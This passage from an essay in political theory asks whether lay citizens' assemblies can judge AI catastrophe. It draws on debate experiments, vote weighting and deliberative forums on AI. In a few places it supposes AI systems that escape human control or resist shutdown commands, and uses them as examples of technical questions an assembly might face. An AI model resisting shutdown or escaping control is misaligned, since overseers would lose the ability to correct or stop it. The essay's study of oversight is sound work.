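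Unequal ability has a similar effect in teams of people and AI systems. A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that these teams usually did better than either the humans or the AI alone when the humans were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because the humans were better at judging when to accept advice on tasks they understood well. If so, members of a lay assembly would gain least from an expert or AI adviser on the subjects where they most need one.

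Participants in all these experiments choose between two options or make a single decision, so the results don't show whether a weaker member can contribute a new idea. In the invented example with six answers, R had a floor of 0 but could move the group on from two answers where P was stuck. Someone like R would have no opportunity to help in a contrast test.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, participants read a debate and then discussed it in an online chat for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. The share of right answers went from 63.0% to 62.2%, because about as many people changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 66 to 71. A short online chat is a poor approximation of a citizens' assembly, but the result shows that discussion can make people more confident without making them more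 accurate.

The same study has some evidence that diversity helps a group recognise a better answer, though only among AI judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied AI judges from 58% to 64%. Panels of seven copies of one model went from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. In the panels of copies, judges in a minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, while the opposite was true in the varied panels. The varied panels combined different models with different invented personal backgrounds, so it's unclear from this experiment which kind of variety helped.

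### The missing measurement of floors

No published study appears to have measured lay people's floors on questions of AI catastrophe, and the debate experiments can't be used to measure them. Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one debate, which is too few to find anyone's worst answer. Rahman and colleagues' judges each saw about nine, but every claim was either true or false, so a single mistake puts a person's floor at the bottom of the scale. Someone who is right 70% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting all nine claims right, so at that accuracy almost everyone would have the lowest possible floor.

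An average can't fill the gap, because it puts only a weak limit on the worst result. Suppose a person starts from n different answers and ends with an average value of A on a scale from 0 to 100. If every other result was perfect, the worst one could be as low as:

100 − n(100 − A), or 0 if this is negative

The more starting points the test includes, the lower a person's worst result can be for the same average. Someone who averages 90 out of 100 from four starting points can't have ended below 60 on any of them, but someone who averages 90 from ten could have ended on the best answer nine times and the worst answer once.

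The superforecasters are an example of this problem. They qualified for the tournament because their average accuracy was excellent, yet as a group they gave a 2.3% chance to an AI success in a mathematics competition that happened within three years. Such a forecast is harmless when it concerns a competition, but a regulator who gave the same probability to an AI system escaping human control might reasonably spend the safety budget on something else.

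This also makes it hard to say whether experts meet a standard that lay people fail. The experts in the tournament were more accurate on average than the graduates, but no one has published a floor for either group. An expert who has thought about AI for 20 years may have fewer bad stopping points than a lay person and still have one just as bad.

The evidence on the never-worse rule is better, because the debate experiments recorded each person's answer before and after the arguments. Even when both sides were represented, people changed between 11% and 15% of right answers to wrong ones. At either rate, an assembly of 101 would almost certainly include people who break the rule. The same figures suggest that most members would keep a good answer when a colleague tried to replace it, if someone had argued for keeping it.

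## Presume capability, screen for it, or build it

An organiser who has to convene an assembly soon can't wait for someone to measure lay people's minimum capability. The organiser can presume that randomly chosen citizens are capable enough, as Landemore does, or test people and give those who do badly less influence or none, which is roughly what Brennan and Romaniega favour. A third option is to teach the members before they decide, and then check whether the teaching worked.

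### Landemore's case for presuming capability

According to Landemore, a majority will go badly wrong only if people judge poorly as individuals and also think alike. She considers this combination implausible in a liberal society that encourages dissent, as long as voters are minimally sophisticated about the question. She extends this to complex and even technical questions if citizens have time to deliberate before they vote, so her presumption of capability relies partly on deliberation to teach them.

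She also puts the burden of proof on her critics. Surveys of public ignorance measure what individuals know but not how differently they think, so in her view the case against democratic decisions is shaky until somebody shows that diversity fails to make up for ignorance. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from low survey scores that an assembly will decide badly. It is a weaker reason to trust an assembly to judge AI catastrophe, because an organiser who wrongly trusts one may not get a second attempt.

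Landemore supports inclusion with a story the sophist Protagoras tells Socrates about ancient Athens. The Athenians listened only to carpenters and engineers when they planned a building or a warship, but let anyone speak when they discussed the public good. AI catastrophe involves both kinds of question. How much risk to accept for faster medical progress is a question about the public good, but whether an off switch works on a system that resists it is more like a question about a warship. Landemore accepts that a democratic body may sometimes choose to hand a problem to experts. Its members still have to recognize which questions are technical, even if they don't have to answer them.

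In reply to critics, Landemore has also offered evidence that people recognise good answers they couldn't have found. In the Wason task, a logic puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 90% get it wrong, but once somebody explains the solution, about 95% can see that it is right. If AI policy were like this, a group would need only one member with a good idea.

But anyone can check the puzzle's solution in a minute. In the debate experiments, judges had to weigh conflicting arguments, and they corrected only 35% to 45% of their wrong answers. It is therefore most reasonable to presume capability when someone can settle the question by showing the members a demonstration, such as whether a particular system obeys a shutdown command.

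### Ignorance and systematic error

In *Let's Keep Democracy*, Brennan cites evidence that typical voters don't know basic political facts and are often misinformed. At the time of the Brexit vote, for example, British people vastly overestimated how many EU immigrants lived in the UK. He adds that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and that rewording a question can change their answers.

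The law professor Ilya Somin makes a related argument in *Why Political Ignorance Undermines the Wisdom of the Many* (2014). He accepts that diversity could improve decisions, but thinks no real democracy is likely to meet Landemore's conditions, because voters know too little and modern government is too large and complex. He is more moderate in *Do Voters Know Enough to Make Good Decisions on Important Issues?* (Cato Unbound, 2013), where he says that voters can decide well in some important situations despite their ignorance, but that this ignorance makes democracy perform much worse overall.

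These findings are about voters, who have little reason to study because one vote among millions almost never changes the result. A member of a hundred-person assembly has more influence, time set aside for learning and only one subject to learn about. Somin's point about the size of government is therefore much weaker for assemblies, but his point about ignorance is weakened less because members arrive with the same misconceptions as everyone else.

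Somin's own remedy is to have people decide more issues by "voting with your feet", which means moving to a place whose policies they prefer. This wouldn't work for AI catastrophe, because moving wouldn't protect anyone from human extinction.

Brennan's argument from systematic error is harder to answer. Kling, who quotes it, calls it Brennan's most devastating criticism. If most citizens are wrong in the same way, their errors don't cancel out and a majority will probably choose the wrong answer. Brennan adds that the Hong-Page theorem doesn't apply either, because citizens who share one incorrect model of the world lack diversity.

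That last step does not follow, because people can be systematically mistaken without all being mistaken. If 3% of the population can avoid a common error, an assembly of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. One such person is enough in relay search, provided the others recognise the improvement.

In *Democracy as the rule of a small many* (2014), the philosopher Jamie Kelly imagines a population for which Brennan would be right. It is a large society that contains every possible way of thinking, but 99.99% of its people share the same one. An assembly of 100 drawn from it has about a 1% chance of including anybody who thinks differently. Kelly argues that large countries tend in this direction because political parties and the media select a few ways of presenting each issue and spread them widely.

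The claim "If we slow down, China wins" could be an example. If nearly every American has heard the issue presented as a race, a lottery within the United States will mostly select people who see it that way. Members of the worldwide assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would come from more varied media environments, so Kelly's objection applies less to it.

*Analytical Democratic Theory* takes a middle position. It holds that individual biases are "not devastating for group problem solving" under the right conditions, and calls for research into which group structures succeed and which fail. On this view, an organiser should rely less on assumptions about the members and more on how the group works.

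### Missing precedents, conflicting values and unknown dangers

One real case from Iceland seems to support the presumption. Seven government experts and 25 lay citizens separately proposed revisions to the constitution's provision on religious freedom. The citizens gathered some of their ideas from the wider public. Landemore judged the citizens' version better, and Brennan agrees.

But he also says the task was relatively easy. The citizens could consult centuries of history and hundreds of constitutions, and could have copied a provision that already worked. He thinks Iceland is unusually well suited to deliberation, because it is small and its people are highly educated and trust each other. An assembly on AI catastrophe has no collection of tested policies to copy, so success in Iceland is weak evidence of how it would do. It could borrow from the rules for other dangerous technologies,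 such as the licensing of nuclear power stations, but its members would have to judge how far the comparison holds.

Critics have also argued that conflicting values favour experts. If members disagree about what matters, they may stop searching before they find the best answer. The result then depends more on how good each member's own stopping points are, and experts are likely to have better ones. In the six-answer example, if both groups start from the worst answer, P moves the diverse group to an answer worth 40, while either of the two members who always stop at d would move their group to one worth 60. If a quarrel ended both discussions after one turn, the less diverse group would have the better answer.

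Landemore has suggested that a divided group could vote for a provisional answer and carry on. This would help, but an early vote could lead the group away from the best answer, and members would need to remember which choices were provisional and return to them. It is also unclear whether experts would do better in a dispute about values, because they disagree about AI at least as sharply as the public does.

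Landemore's argument from unpredictability is weaker for an assembly with a single known subject, but it still partly applies because nobody knows what form the danger will take. A virologist, a prison guard and a bank's fraud investigator might each notice something the others miss.

Romaniega replies that organisers are also uncertain about people's abilities. He thinks that if nobody knows what problems will come up, it would be prudent to choose people competent enough to handle them. Both arguments are sound within limits. The first is a reason to include many kinds of people in the discussion, and Romaniega's is a reason to be careful about who can change the final decision.

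### Excluding the least capable

Ancell (2016), in *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)*, argues that Hong and Page's results undermine Landemore's conclusion because they suggest that at least some non-democratic alternatives would make better decisions. Brennan, in *Is Democracy Going Out of Fashion?* (2016), on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, describes one such alternative, a system that excludes only the most ignorant 5% and so keeps almost all of the diversity. He says Landemore never considers such a system and compares rule by everyone only with rule by a few. A group of economics doctoral students may together know more than one star professor, but the professor may easily know more than an entire high school.

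This is a strong objection to Landemore's case for universal voting, but it matters less for an assembly, because the lottery already leaves out nearly everyone. Excluding the bottom 5% from the lottery would change about five seats in a hundred. Suppose that five members of a 101-person assembly are right 30% of the time and the rest 55%, and that they vote independently. The majority is then right about 78% of the time. Replacing the five with people who are right 55% of the time raises this to 84%, a modest gain.

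Romaniega offers what he calls a corrected version of Landemore's claim that numbers trump ability. In his version, under the right conditions, including everyone whose ability is above a certain threshold makes good answers more likely than including people without regard to ability. He says this supports a form of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. But he doesn't advocate the corrected theorem, because he finds the Hong-Page framework unenlightening.

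The corrected version leaves open where the threshold is and what exactly it measures. In Romaniega's model, the able group consists of people who never make an answer worse. His argument therefore supports screening for that trait, but gives no reason to think a quiz about AI or a general intelligence test would be an adequate substitute.

Any screening test makes mistakes. Suppose that organisers admit only applicants who never settle on a disastrous policy in the test. Sound applicants never do, while flawed applicants do so from one starting answer in ten. The markers recognise every disaster, but also mark 5% of acceptable results as disastrous by mistake. If each result is independent, the test works as follows:

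| Starting answers tested | Sound applicants rejected | Flawed applicants admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 23% | 46% |
| 10 | 40% | 21% |
| 20 | 64% | 4% |

A longer test rejects more of the flawed applicants, but also more of the sound ones. Having a second person mark every failed test would reduce wrongful rejections, unless both markers make the same mistakes.

Even an error-free test would exclude some useful people, such as R in the six-answer example, because it can't measure what a person adds to a particular group.

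### Giving some members more votes

Romaniega prefers weighting votes to excluding people. Every vote would have a weight of at least 1, and the votes of people who reason better would tend to have more. He accepts that any measure of reasoning will contain errors, and presents the idea as a preliminary proposal to test. Weighting suits an assembly that drafts a policy and then votes on it, because someone like R can still contribute ideas to the draft.

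If people vote independently on a question with two equally likely answers, and each is right with a known probability p, the most accurate weights are proportional to:

ln(p / (1 − p))

Someone who is right 90% of the time should therefore have more than five times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. Someone who does no better than a coin toss should have a weight of 0, and someone who is usually wrong should have a negative weight. Romaniega's minimum of 1 rules out zero and negative weights, so his scheme gives up some accuracy to include everyone.

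How much weighting helps depends on the test. Suppose 20 members of a 101-person assembly are right 70% of the time and the other 81 are right 45% of the time. Twenty people get three votes each and everyone else gets one.

| Who gets three votes | Chance that the majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | About 50% |
| The 20 best judges | About 85% |
| 10 of the best judges and 10 others | About 65% |
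| 20 people chosen at random | About 50% |

A test that is wrong about half of the people it selects is still useful here. But a test can also select for a trait that makes people worse judges. Suppose the 20 members with the best scores on an AI quiz work in the industry, and their familiarity with ordinary systems makes them right only 40% of the time about dangerous ones, while the other 81 members are right 55% of the time. If every member has one vote, the majority recognises a dangerous system about 66% of the time. If each of the 20 has three votes, that falls to about 40%.

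Whoever writes the test therefore has a lot of power. In *Response to Brennan*, Landemore describes Brennan's solution as having randomly selected groups of citizens design the questionnaires, then weighting votes by the results. She objects that this is still too elitist and ignores what existing experiments in deliberation have found.

Brennan's plan also relies on ordinary citizens to decide what a competent voter should know. Deciding this may be easier than being competent. A person who couldn't judge a shutdown mechanism might still see that voters should know whether AI systems have resisted shutdown. But citizens who all believe that a machine has no motives probably wouldn't think to ask about resistance.

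A test could also change who has influence. According to an article in Democracy Journal, Brennan suggests that political knowledge may be "negatively correlated" with being Black and "strongly negatively correlated" with being a woman. If a test of AI knowledge had similar results, the people with extra votes would be disproportionately white men. Organisers could set quotas for each group, but quotas wouldn't show whether the test measured the right ability. Unequal votes would also make it harder for an assembly to persuade rival governments that nobody had rigged the result.

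### What deliberations on AI have changed

Organisers of deliberations usually try to build capability by giving people briefing materials, access to experts and time to talk. The best-documented case is a forum that Meta, Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team held in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 participants in four countries spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about AI chatbots, alternating between small groups and sessions in which competing experts answered their questions. A control group of 1,108 people only completed surveys.

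| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 |
| Thought AI had a positive impact, before | 77.6% | 56.4% | 65.8% | 49.8% |
| Thought so afterwards | 81.7% | 61.0% | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| Had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, before | 62.0% | 61.7% | 64.2% | 59.5% |
| Had used one afterwards | 74.3% | 69.0% | 73.6% | 71.3% |

Chang and colleagues treat gains in knowledge separately from changes in attitude, but one of their attitude questions also concerns a fact. Participants said whether they agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, which they do. Agreement rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States, but by only 2.9 in Brazil and 3.9 in Germany. People can therefore learn much more from the same kind of event in one country than in another.

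The more favourable view of AI is harder to interpret. Participants may have corrected exaggerated fears, or they may have become more comfortable with AI because they had just tried it. Those who took part may also have been unusual. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum attended, whereas 74% of the control group completed the final survey, so comparing the two groups is less reliable than a fully randomised experiment.

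*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) found a similar change. Participants discussed the use of AI in relocating refugees, helping unemployed people into work and deciding on parole. They became more supportive of these uses overall after learning more about them. The study had a control group, so it is good evidence that the event as a whole changed opinions, but it is weaker evidence that knowledge caused the change, because participants also heard from one another.

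Neither result shows that people became better judges. Support for AI in parole decisions could rise because people understood the system or because they overlooked a flaw. An organiser working on AI catastrophe should be especially careful not to treat growing support or growing fear as a sign of learning.

Later events have covered other parts of the subject. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a forum with around 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of around 1,000. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, 254 Americans, 52 of them from Colorado, discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that decide matters such as jobs and housing. The control groups had 340 people.

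In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which can plan and act for their users. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. This resembles a search for better policies, since the participants moved from a cautious answer to a conditional one. Whether the new answer is better depends on whether users would read what they were approving.

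*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a deliberation on AI governance in general, held by the Taiwanese project vTaiwan. Participants discussed five statements that had divided people online and gave their opinions before and afterwards. In a survey at the end, they reported having learned from each other. But people can feel better informed without judging any better, as happened in the online chats in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment.

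### Facts, floors and recognition

None of these deliberations was about AI catastrophe, and none of the results described here shows whether people's floors rose. Someone can learn facts without their floor rising at all. Ben, one of the invented people in the test of six policies, twice stopped at a safety report written by the company itself, which was worth 30. A weekend course could teach him 20 facts about AI without getting him past that policy.

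But suppose that he learns to ask one question about any safety claim: has anyone outside the company checked it? He would then move on from the company's report to outside inspectors, and from there to the best policy, as he did in the original test. His lowest result would rise from 30 to 100, although a quiz might show almost no gain in knowledge. (He might still get stuck at D, which nobody used as a starting point.)

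Teaching people to recognise better answers is another separate task. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed for statements during a discussion strongly predicted how the group's opinions shifted afterwards. The link was stronger when speakers justified their statements well but no stronger when their arguments were new, which suggests that group members respond to reasons and not just to novelty.

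A well-justified argument can still have a false conclusion. A member might persuade an assembly to replace inspections with company safety reports by giving excellent reasons but leaving out one decisive fact. Members therefore need practice with persuasive arguments for bad policies as well as good ones.

An organiser can find out whether such practice works by giving it to a random half of a group and testing everyone on new cases. Suppose untaught people abandon a wrong answer 35% of the time, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, and teaching raises this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the organiser needs about 170 people in each half who start with the wrong answer. With 50 such people in each half, teaching would have to raise the rate by about 27 percentage points for the same chance of detection. A single assembly is too small for this, so several organisers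 would need to use the same test and pool their results.

Teaching can also reduce diversity. Landemore observes that people trained in the same school and trade tend to think more alike, and members who all attend the same course could too. If the course taught everyone to demand outside inspectors and look no further, each person's floor would rise to 80, but nobody would find the policy worth 100. Two precautions are to have members write down their own proposals before the first briefing and to give different small groups different teachers.

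### A decision procedure

1. Divide the question. Presume that members can say what they want to protect and how much risk they would accept. Don't presume that they can judge technical claims or compare policies.
2. Run a pilot with people from the same lottery pool. Start them from both good and bad policies, and test them separately on dangerous and safe systems. If they rarely make an answer worse, don't settle on anything below existing policy, and mostly recognise both improvements and changes for the worse, go ahead without screening.
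3. If the pilot reveals a weakness, teach people to overcome that weakness and test them again on new cases. Compare them with people who had no teaching.
4. If most people still can't tell better policies from worse ones, change the voting before changing the membership. Have critics from outside the assembly argue against every amendment. Use weighted votes only if the test has predicted how well people do on new cases. Keep everyone in the discussion.
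5. If that fails too, give the technical questions to experts with different employers and different views. Let the assembly decide what level of risk is acceptable on each expert's estimate.
6. If there is no time for a pilot, teach the members anyway, let them hear both sides, and avoid decisions that nobody can reverse. A later body can end a temporary halt, but it can't recall an AI system that thousands of people have already copied.

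Organisers can easily check on the assembly while it is working by planting flaws in practice drafts. They tell members at the start that some of these drafts will contain a serious defect, such as an inspection scheme that lets the company choose the inspector, and count how many members notice it.

| Choice | Signs that it is failing |
| --- | --- |
| Presume capability | Most members miss the planted flaws. Small groups that start from different drafts all stop at the same poor policy. |
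| Screen for it | People who passed do no better on new cases than people who failed. A different panel of experts would have passed different people. Those who passed nearly all propose the same thing. |
| Build it | Quiz scores or confidence rise, but members still miss the planted flaws. Their proposals become more alike. Groups with different teachers each adopt their own teacher's view. |

The organisers should decide before the first session how to respond if one of these signs appears. If they wait until the recommendations are almost finished, they will be tempted to explain it away.
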